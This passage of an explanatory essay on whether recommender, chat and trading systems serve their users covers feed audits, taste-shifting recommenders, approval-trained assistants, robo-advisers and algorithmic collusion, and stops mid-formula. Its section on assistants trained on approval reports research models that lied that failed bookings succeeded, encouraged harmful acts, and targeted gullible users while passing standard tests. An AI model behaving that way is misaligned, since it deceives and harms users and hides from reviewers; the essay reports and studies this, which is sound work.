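Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers about the chronological tweets varied. Authors in the engagement feed expressed more anger, by 0.47. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average tweet from the engagement feed would express more anger than about 68% of the chronological ones. Partisanship and hostility to the other political side were each higher by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the engagement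 feed's tweets, by 0.17, and slightly better about their own side, by 0.08.

Readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey when they saw the engagement feed. Happiness and anxiety each rose by 0.12, sadness by 0.09 and anger by 0.27. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and anger to fall, reasoning that a company would keep whatever brought people back.

Whether readers wanted the engagement feed's tweets depended on the subject. Overall, they rated its tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Political tweets also showed the largest increases in anger, by 0.75 in what authors expressed and 0.37 in what readers felt. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with its ranking than without it.

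Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each participant from the same twenty or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader had said they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the ten highest-scoring tweets made up the feed. This feed was less angry, less partisan and happier than the engagement feed. It was also more comfortable for the reader, in a way that may not be good for anyone else. The drop in hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as in the engagement feed. Most of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the other side.

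When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, readers saw much less hostility and no more tweets from their own side. That suggests the problem is fixable, but the researchers had only twenty tweets to choose from, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so the result is weak evidence of what a company could do with thousands. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study observed them at only one point in time.

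### Values on X

Epstein and colleagues looked beyond single posts to users' values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X, in proportions that matched the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Each user filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected each user's "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts the user follows, and "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks. The researchers trained a language model on human judgements and used it to label the values each post expressed.

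The researchers could then see which posts from followed accounts X promoted into "For You" and whether those posts expressed particular values. X tended to promote posts that expressed tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society. It tended to demote posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for everyone.

Epstein and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare this with what users cared about. They ranked the 19 values by how important each was to a user, and again by how strongly the feed promoted each one. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.30 for the posts of the accounts people followed, so people had on the whole chosen accounts that shared their values. It averaged −0.15 for what the algorithm promoted from among those posts, so the ranking leaned slightly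 against the choices people had made about whom to follow.

The lean was much stronger for one party, and the reactions that people gave suggest why.

| Rank correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

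People like and repost what agrees with their values. Replies are different, especially for Democrats, who seem to reply to posts they object to. Only 6.8% of the reactions in the study were replies, but the algorithm gives each one a weight of up to 27, so they have a lot of influence. Epstein and colleagues propose a loop in which Democrats argue with posts that offend their values, the algorithm learns to predict more replies, and it shows them more such posts. Across the platform, the posts with the most reactions also tend to express values closer to those of Republicans, who would then have less to argue with.

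The researchers found the same gap between the parties in a second study, run as a check. The correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. X's feed therefore seems to work against the values of Democrats and to be roughly neutral for Republicans, so it may be wrong to say that it works against its users' values in general. Users of both parties overestimated how closely the feed matched their values, though Democrats rated the match lower than Republicans did.

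The evidence for the loop is weaker than the evidence for the misalignment it is meant to explain. The data on individual reactions cover 961 reactions from 149 participants, and 6.8% of those would be about 65 replies. The weight of 27 comes from documentation that Twitter published in 2023, a year before the researchers collected the feeds. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. Stanford University's public summary of the work, *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, goes further than the data when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Users in both parties were more likely to like and repost content they agreed with.

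### Should anyone trust what people say they want?

A defender of engagement ranking can answer that people describe themselves too favourably in surveys. Someone may sincerely tell a researcher that she wants long reports on the climate and then find them boring. On this view, her clicks are more reliable evidence of what she wants, and a company that overruled them would be giving her the feed she would like others to see her reading.

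Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) addressed this worry in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. They studied Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. To reduce the temptation to show off, the researchers asked them to build a feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants gave that person more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed did, and rated the result as more satisfying. They also kept some entertaining and popular posts, so they weren't just describing an ideal. But there were only 20 participants, and the researchers deliberately excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the study helps to explain the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

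The objection is also weaker against Milli and colleagues' survey than against a questionnaire about values, where people may give high-minded answers. The survey asked people about a particular tweet they had just read, which leaves less room for such answers. Participants also rated the engagement feed's tweets slightly higher overall, which they would have had little reason to do if they were merely posing.

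People also keep using algorithmic feeds. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that 76% of the active American users in its experiment were already using X's algorithmic feed when the experiment began in 2023, although they could switch to a chronological one with a tap. The algorithmic feed was the default, so some of them may never have made a choice. The experiment is more informative, because it randomly assigned nearly 5,000 people to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, people moved to the algorithmic one were 5 percentage points less likely to cut down on X than those who kept the chronological feed. The move also raised a composite measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, but did not significantly change reported wellbeing.

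Based on the table of moreish content, we would expect small changes to produce more use with no measurable gain in wellbeing. But the result fits a more innocent explanation equally well: a slightly better feed may be a slightly better way to pass the time, and affect people's lives too little for a survey to detect. At the least, the result is evidence against the idea that the ranking itself, rather than social media as a whole, was making adult users miserable.

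The largest null result comes from the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to a summary by Gauthier and colleagues, this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. If engagement ranking were worsening people's views of one another, one might have expected those views to improve when it was switched off.

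There are two reasons to be cautious about that result. The experiment changed the feeds of individual participants while everyone else kept posting under the old algorithm, so, as Milli and colleagues observe, it can't show what happens when a ranking changes what people write. Switching an algorithm off also may not undo its earlier effects, which matters for whether feeds change people's opinions. But the experiment is mostly irrelevant to whether users get what they want, because a feed can leave someone's politics unchanged and still fill her evening with posts she would rather have skipped.

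### Ranking by something else

Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that tested alternatives to ranking by engagement on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by engagement, as the big platforms do. A more diverse feed exposed people to less toxic content, and they enjoyed the platform as much as before. This is encouraging because a company that fears losing users is unlikely to adopt a feed they find dull.

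A more ambitious idea is to let users set the objective. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) use a language model to label how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 values. The user gives every value a weight, positive to see more of it and negative to see less. The software combines the labels and weights into a score for each post and sorts the posts by score. Ordinary feeds rank posts in much the same way, but with weights chosen by the company.

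In a first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire about values. In a second, with 250, people adjusted the controls themselves and watched their feed change. Participants then saw their usual engagement feed and the new one side by side, without labels, and had to pick the one that followed their values. They generally could, although it became harder as they adjusted more values at once, until the difficulty levelled off.

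Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 of the resulting feeds with the engagement ranking of the same posts and found almost no relation between the two orders. The average Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put pairs of posts in the same order, was 0.06. This means that the rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from two random orders.

These experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, not whether they were glad to have it. It would take weeks of ordinary use to find out whether people keep their chosen weights or go back to the default when they are tired. Chosen weights also carry the echo-chamber risk that Milli and colleagues found in their third feed. Epstein told 404 Media that "value echo chambers", in which people see only what agrees with their values, would be "a very scary and dark reality".

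Job recommendations make a useful comparison, because people search for work more deliberately than they scroll and the benefit is easier to define. An employment website might rank vacancies by how much a person would like the job, by how likely she is to get it, or by how likely she is to apply. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, argue that all three are wrong in principle. In their model, what a vacancy is worth to a job seeker is

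Value = p × σ × log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

Here p is the chance that an application succeeds. The surplus Δ is the amount by which the job's appeal exceeds the minimum that would make it worth applying, given p. That minimum rises as p falls, since applications take effort and rejections hurt. Finally, σ measures how much people's tastes vary in ways that the website can't predict, and it is 1 in these examples.

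For example, a pleasant job might have a surplus of 1 and a 50% chance of success, and a dream job a surplus of 2 and a 10% chance. The model implies that a job seeker would apply for the pleasant job 73% of the times she saw it, and for the dream job 88%. A website that ranks by predicted applications therefore puts the dream job first. But the pleasant job is worth more to her (0.5 × 1.31 = 0.66) than the dream job (0.1 × 2.13 = 0.21), so the website should have put the pleasant one first. Her decision to apply shows only that a vacancy is worth the trouble, not how much she stands to gain from it.

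Bied and colleagues tested such rankings in two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. The first started from two existing systems, one that matched jobs to job seekers' stated preferences and one that predicted who would be hired. Job seekers responded better to combinations of the two than to either alone. The second experiment added a ranking by predicted applications and another that approximated the ideal formula as closely as the researchers could. Both new rankings did much better than the original systems, particularly in clicks and applications. By the model's own measure of benefit, the near-ideal ranking did best, but only modestly better than the ranking by predicted applications.

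In this setting, predicting what people do came close to serving them. One reason may be that applying for a job takes thought. Reposts on X, which people use to vouch for something in front of their followers, also tracked users' values far better than replies did. Behaviour may be a reasonable guide to what people want when it is deliberate but a poor one when it is reflexive. If so, the choice of which acts to count would matter more than the choice between behaviour and surveys. But the French study's measure of benefit assumes that people apply only when they expect to gain from it. It doesn't allow for impulsive applications, so it couldn't have detected the kind of gap that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The experiments also weren't designed to show whether the better rankings got more people into work.

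### What courts have found

Most of this evidence concerns adults, but American courts have been hearing claims that engagement-driven design injures children. In Los Angeles, a woman known as K.G.M. argued that social media companies had built their products to encourage compulsive use, and that this had given her anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body as a child. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. According to Computer Weekly's *What an LA County Court case means for the future*, the jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their apps, and the companies must pay $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that a judge let the verdict stand in June.

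The sums are small for companies of that size, but K.G.M. is the first of about 1,600 plaintiffs in a consolidated action. Her lawyers also got around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, by basing the claim on the design of the products rather than the content of the posts.

New Mexico won a larger judgment in August 2026, when a judge ruled that Meta had helped fuel a mental health crisis among the state's young people and ordered it to pay $567 million for treatment and prevention, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports. The judge refused the state's request to change Meta's recommendation systems because ordering a company to alter its algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of speech, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge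 slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He did require Meta to improve how it estimates users' ages, and to try within two years to build a model better at identifying children under 13. In the same month Meta agreed to pay $17.1 billion to settle similar claims by other states, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day': New Mexico Judge Orders Meta to Pay $25 Billion*, which takes the figure from Reuters.

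A settlement isn't a finding of fault, and neither trial set out to measure whether a ranking matched its users' preferences. The judgments order the companies to pay for an effect that an engagement objective leaves out. This helps a fifteen-year-old who is still watching at one in the morning only if the company expects to pay often enough that taking her sleep into account becomes cheaper. Meta has said it will appeal against the New Mexico ruling, and both companies are appealing against the one in Los Angeles.

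## Can a recommender score better by changing its users?

What people watch affects what they like, but audits that compare feeds with people's stated preferences take those preferences as given. Someone who sees a few cricket matches may come to enjoy cricket, and an app that shows her cricket will then get more clicks from her. A recommender can therefore raise its score either by finding what a person already likes or by changing her tastes. Whether it gains from changing them depends largely on how far into the future its designers count rewards.

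### Why changing a taste can pay

Suppose an app recommends one of two kinds of content, A or B, to a viewer each day for two days. She clicks on A with probability 0.3 on either day. She clicks on B with probability 0.2 on the first day, but seeing it changes her taste, and the probability rises to 0.5 on the second day.

| Content shown on both days | Day one | Day two | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
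| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

A system that maximises each day's clicks separately picks A, so the viewer never acquires the taste for B. One that maximises the two-day total picks B, because it loses 0.1 of a click on the first day but gains 0.2 on the second. If the new taste lasted, 30 days of B would bring 14.7 clicks, compared with 9 for A. Even if the designers value tomorrow's click less than today's, B still wins as long as they value it more than half as much.

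The arithmetic doesn't show whether the change is good for her, since B could be cricket or gambling videos. The one-day system isn't entirely safe either. If it shows her B once by chance, as recommenders do when they try out new content, B will be the better choice the next day and the system will keep showing it.

Engineers who want a system to optimise for longer-term results often use reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a growing trend towards using reinforcement learning to optimise long-term engagement.

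### Software whose reward depends on the user

The two-day app is one case of a more general situation, which Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) set out in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*. A program chooses what to offer, the user responds, and the response determines the program's reward. Burr and colleagues describe both sides as picking the action with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. The program can influence the user's choice in four ways:

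- Coercion removes some of the user's options or attaches conditions to them. A viewer who can't skip a promotional video has to watch it to reach the clip she came for.
- Deception leads the user to misjudge an option, as when a headline promises something that the article doesn't contain.
- Trading offers the user something that benefits both sides. She finds a film she enjoys and the program gets its click.
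- Nudging exploits a predictable bias or habit of mind without misrepresenting anything, for example by using social pressure to get her to share a news story. It may help her or harm her.

In all four cases, the user's values stay the same and her picture of the world changes little. Burr and colleagues treat lasting changes in the user separately, as "second-order effects". Long use may alter her beliefs, such as her idea of what most people think, or her values, as in behavioural addiction. These effects can arise unintentionally, because the user learns too.

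The switch from A to B comes from the sequence of recommendations, and each one could be fair to the viewer. She clicks on B each time because she wants to see it. A regulator who checked every recommendation for deception or coercion would find none.

Some software, however, doesn't benefit from keeping users longer. A search engine has usually succeeded when the user finds the right link and leaves.

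### What simulated users reveal

Nobody can observe a person's tastes directly, so researchers have mostly studied this problem with simulated users, whose tastes they can look up. But the researchers also decide how those users respond, and in all three simulations below, they designed the users so that recommendations could change their tastes. The results therefore can't establish how easily real people's tastes change, but they show whether a recommender learns to change users' tastes when doing so improves its score.

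*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that avoiding the problem by training systems to pursue only the next click is harder than it sounds. The first tests used a simple game in which each program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. A program trained only on the current round should defect, and with ordinary training nearly all of them did.

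The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many programs side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the copies' settings. Each program still learned only from the current round, but in large populations many now cooperated. A program inclined to cooperate had probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tended to have a higher score when programs were copied.

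This is selection in the biological sense, and it favoured foresight that no individual program had learned. A company that runs several versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one with the most viewing may do something similar, even if every version only predicts the next click. The problem can also arise without selection. Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any copying, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards.

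Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that scored its recommender on how accurately it predicted clicks. Showing a reader an article always made readers of her type more interested in its topic. It also made them more or less likely to return, depending on how much the article interested them. The recommender could therefore score better by making readers more predictable or by driving away the unpredictable ones. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but readers' interests changed faster and further, and so did the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra change in readers appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit their influence on readers.

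The proposed remedy was to rotate the programs among several copies of the environment, so that if one program changed its users, the next program would get the benefit. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, asked whether a recommender would learn to polarise people to get more clicks from them later. Their program made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever she saw an article from the opposing side, she became more likely to click on her own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. The researchers based this effect on evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase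 polarisation, but said they had greatly simplified it.

The program learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed a left-wing user left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed her politics. In the second quarter it showed her mostly right-wing articles, which she rarely clicked on. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which she now clicked on more often than before. This can increase total clicks because 15 left-wing articles at the 75% limit would bring 11.25 clicks, nearly as many as the 12 from 30 articles at her original 40%, and clicks from the first half can make up the difference. The program did the reverse with right-wing users, and it treated new users with similar views the same way. It did not use this strategy on centrists, because it couldn't change their preferences.

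The program gained little from polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple recommender that chose sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. This simple recommender earned similar rewards without a strategy of polarising anyone. Yet the program learned the polarising strategy again every time the researchers retrained it. A company therefore can't assume that its system will leave users' opinions alone just because there is little money in changing them.

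Carroll and colleagues wanted to detect such changes before a company releases a recommender. They simulated users who all started with similar tastes. Users with certain other tastes would choose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A system trained to look ahead moved most users towards one such set of tastes. A system that didn't look ahead moved them in the same direction, but less far.

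The researchers then scored each system's recommendations by users' tastes at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed. They also trained a version whose reward gave the three scores equal weight.

| Engagement measured by | Short-sighted | Looks ahead | Looks ahead, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
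| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that looked ahead got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but what it showed users had no value when judged by their original tastes. The combined reward largely fixed this, but engagement was about 30% lower than with the unrestrained system. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company funded by advertising might disagree.

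A real company couldn't look up its users' tastes and would have to infer them from clicks. When the researchers did this with a model trained on past choices, the model still ranked the systems correctly. But it overestimated the worst one, an unrestrained system trained on the model's own simulated users. It estimated the sum of that system's three scores at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36.

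### What happened to people on X

Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment on X measured political opinions as well as use. Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one for about seven weeks moved their opinions in a conservative direction. About 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about its 55th percentile. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party didn't measurably change.

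Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm had already changed whom they followed. It had shown people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow such accounts. Posts from those accounts would then keep appearing after the algorithm was off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of the comparison group. The same effect could also explain why the political attitudes of Meta's users didn't change when researchers switched off their feed algorithms in 2020.

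People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control, and that could explain some of the asymmetry. The effect also seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely moved.

The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change its users' opinions, but not that X gained from the change. Engagement also rose, but the algorithmic feed favoured posts with far more likes and comments, which could have held people's attention without changing their politics. The ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023 contains no term for what a reader will like next month, so the shift in opinions was probably a by-product. To find out whether X gained from the shift, researchers would have to check whether users whose opinions changed became easier to predict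 or stayed longer than users whose opinions didn't.

### Assistants trained on approval

A chat assistant writes its own replies instead of choosing among other people's posts, so it can adapt much more closely to each user. If its developer rewards it for users' approval, it faces the same incentive as a feed rewarded for clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, because its replies had become too flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included other changes, so we can't tell from this episode how much that reward contributed.

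*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied such a reward on its own. The researchers began with a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. A second model played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the first model towards replies that earned a thumbs up and away from those that earned a thumbs down, and repeated the cycle several times.

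In one setting, the model tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave it a thumbs up if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them. In both cases, the model exploited weaknesses that the users already had.

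A third setting is closer to the two-day app. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. The conversations also lasted only two turns, and when they tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further.

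Their most worrying result came from a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice. These users' descriptions included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful advice while giving everyone else sensible advice. Such behaviour is easy to miss. Even if every conversation with those users went wrong, a reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none of them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model scored about the same as before training.

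The remedies worked only partly. Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training improved the therapy model's test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data often helped. It stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant began to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

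The researchers simulated all the users and chose which behaviour those users would reward. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the model needs only a small minority of users to reward that behaviour. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings made models better at misleading real people about factual and coding questions. Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users in one respect, because a model normally knows nothing about the rater and can't tailor its reply to that rater's weaknesses.

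### Which preferences count?

So far, "harm" has meant harm by a standard the user already held, which becomes a problem when the system has changed that standard. Suppose the click probabilities in the two-day example also measure how much the viewer values each kind of content. By her taste on day one, two days of B are worth 0.4 and two days of A are worth 0.6, so the app should have shown her A. By her taste on day two, B is worth 1.0. A is still worth 0.6 if her liking for it hasn't changed, so the app was right to show her B.

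Judging a recommender only by a user's current preferences makes every successful manipulation look like good service. Carroll and colleagues observe that ordinary engagement measures work this way, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided she stayed engaged. But judging it only by her original preferences counts all learning as damage. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics of her own accord. A system relying on its old record of her tastes would keep showing her very little politics, which would justifiably annoy her.

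Carroll and colleagues' third standard, the tastes she would have developed with a random feed, is meant as a compromise between these two. Ideally, they would know how her preferences would develop if she could see everything available and had full control over the process. A random feed removes the recommender's influence, but it isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever is on the platform. If most of the clips on an app promote gambling, most of a random feed will too. The researchers added the three standards together, which reduces the risk of relying on a bad one, but somebody still has to choose how much weight each gets.

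It may be more promising to ask how a preference changed. Krueger and colleagues don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence, so they would rather remove a system's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same. Kasirzadeh and Evans say a system exploits its influence if the same training would have led to different recommendations in a world where recommendations couldn't affect preferences. This test is precise and avoids having to rank old tastes against new ones, but nobody can train a system in such a world outside a simulation. The test would also count some harmless systems as exploitative. For example, an app that teaches Italian might choose easy stories so that a learner comes to enjoy harder ones, which is what she signed up for.

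Unlike the learner, the viewer of a feed usually hasn't agreed to the change beforehand. Even prior agreement settles little for a fifteen-year-old, because her tastes will change a great deal in the next two years whatever she watches, and neither her earlier nor her later tastes are obviously the real ones. One could tell her afterwards how the change came about and who earned money from it, then ask whether she is glad of it. Her answer is probably better evidence than her clicks, but a feed that has changed her tastes may have changed her answer too.

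## Whom do automated trading and investment systems serve?

An investor's interests are easier to state than a viewer's, and an app is unlikely to change how much she wants money. Software now does much of the work between her savings and the market. It may choose her portfolio, send her orders to an exchange and trade against her when they arrive. Such a system can fail the company that runs it, or it can benefit the company at the expense of its clients or other people in the market.

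### A fault that cost the operator

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because a program that filled customers' orders failed to stop. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

The program split each large order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had originally stopped that function once an order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether the old function still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function. When customers'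 orders arrived on 1 August, they triggered the old function on the eighth server, which kept buying and selling with no working counter to stop it.

In 45 minutes, Knight's systems turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, they had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

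Knight's customers may have noticed little, since one part of its system had recorded their orders as filled. Other investors gained or lost depending on which side of Knight's trades they were on. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The SEC (2013) settled with Knight for $12 million, in its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. Losing $10 million a minute gave Knight a strong reason to fix the problem even without a regulator, but much less reason to worry about other investors who had bought at the wrong price.

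### Schwab's cash

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, by contrast, seems to have worked as Schwab intended. It is a robo-adviser, a program that chooses and adjusts a client's investments. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory fee, but the program kept part of each portfolio in cash. Schwab moved that cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out. Schwab then kept the difference between the interest earned on the loans and the interest paid to clients.

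Suppose a client has $50,000 in such a program, which holds $5,000 of it in cash at 0.5% interest. If a safe bond would have paid 3%, she gives up $125 a year. If the bank lends her cash at 3%, it gains the same $125 after paying her interest. She is in effect paying an unbilled annual fee of 0.25% on her whole account.

According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that the cash held in its robo-adviser portfolios would, under most market conditions, make clients less money for the same risk. Yet from 2015 to 2018 Schwab told clients that it set the amount of cash through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's director of enforcement, said that the company actually set it according to how much money it wanted to make. Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187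 million, including a $135 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

If the findings are right, this was a conflict of interest and not an incomplete proxy, because Schwab could already measure what the cash cost its clients. A better forecasting model wouldn't have helped the clients. The problem didn't depend on machine learning either, since a spreadsheet with the cash percentage typed in would have caused the same harm.

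The case concerned what Schwab had failed to disclose. *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* tells clients that the company earns income from the cash and that this lowers performance "under certain market conditions". This disclosure helps a client who reads the brochure and compares it with a rival's, but many people choose a robo-adviser to avoid that work.

In July 2023, the SEC proposed a rule that would have required brokers and investment advisers to examine the predictive technology they used with investors. If the technology put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. Under such a rule, Schwab would have had to prevent its income from cash from influencing how much cash the program held, even if it fully disclosed the arrangement.

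Financial firms and two of the five SEC commissioners objected that the proposal defined technology so broadly that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, that existing law already dealt with conflicts of interest, and that firms might abandon useful tools to avoid the cost of checking them. The complaint about breadth has some merit, but a rule limited to sophisticated AI would have missed much of the problem, as Schwab's cash allocations show.

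The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with thirteen others, and said that any future rule would start from a new proposal. Advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and brokers must still act in the best interest of retail customers when they recommend an investment. The law against fraud, under which the SEC pursued Schwab, also still applies to advisers. But an adviser can generally keep a conflict of interest if it explains the conflict fully and the client consents.

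### A market with two informed traders

A trading program can also serve its operator well, without breaking any promise to a client, at the expense of others in the market. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether such programs could learn to hold back from competing with one another without being told to.

In their simulated market, people trade a new short-lived asset in each round, such as an option that is about to expire. Its value becomes public at the end of the round. There are four kinds of participant:

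- Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, learn the value in advance.
- Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore the news and buy more when the price is below the asset's usual value. They could be pension funds hedging a risk or amateurs following patterns in price charts.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but can't tell them apart. It sets the price, balancing the cost of holding unwanted assets against the cost of pricing them wrongly.

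The price rises with the combined orders of speculators and noise traders:

Price = usual value + λ × (speculators' orders + noise traders' orders)

Here λ is the amount each extra share moves the price. Suppose the usual value is $100, the value this round is $112, and every 100 shares bought add $1 to the price. Two speculators, A and B, know this round's value, and the noise traders happen not to trade.

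| A's order | B's order | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $108 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 400 | 300 | $107 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 300 | 300 | $106 | $1,800 | $1,800 |

If both order 400 shares, neither can do better by changing its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. In a cartel, each would order 300, because smaller orders leave a larger gap between price and value for the two to share. But if B orders 300, A earns more by ordering 400. Human traders in this position would usually need an agreement to keep their orders small, and antitrust law is designed to catch such agreements.

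Dou and colleagues measure collusion by the share of the cartel's extra profit that the speculators capture:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example, an average profit of $1,750 gives 150/200, or 0.75. Speculators would make that profit by ordering 350 shares each, so moving halfway from the competitive order to the cartel's earns them three-quarters of the cartel's extra profit.

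### How the programs learn

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every order size. A situation consists of the last round's price, the last round's value and the current value. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates how much profit the program will make from now on if it places that order in that situation and the best-looking orders afterwards. Following each round, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

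New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next situation)

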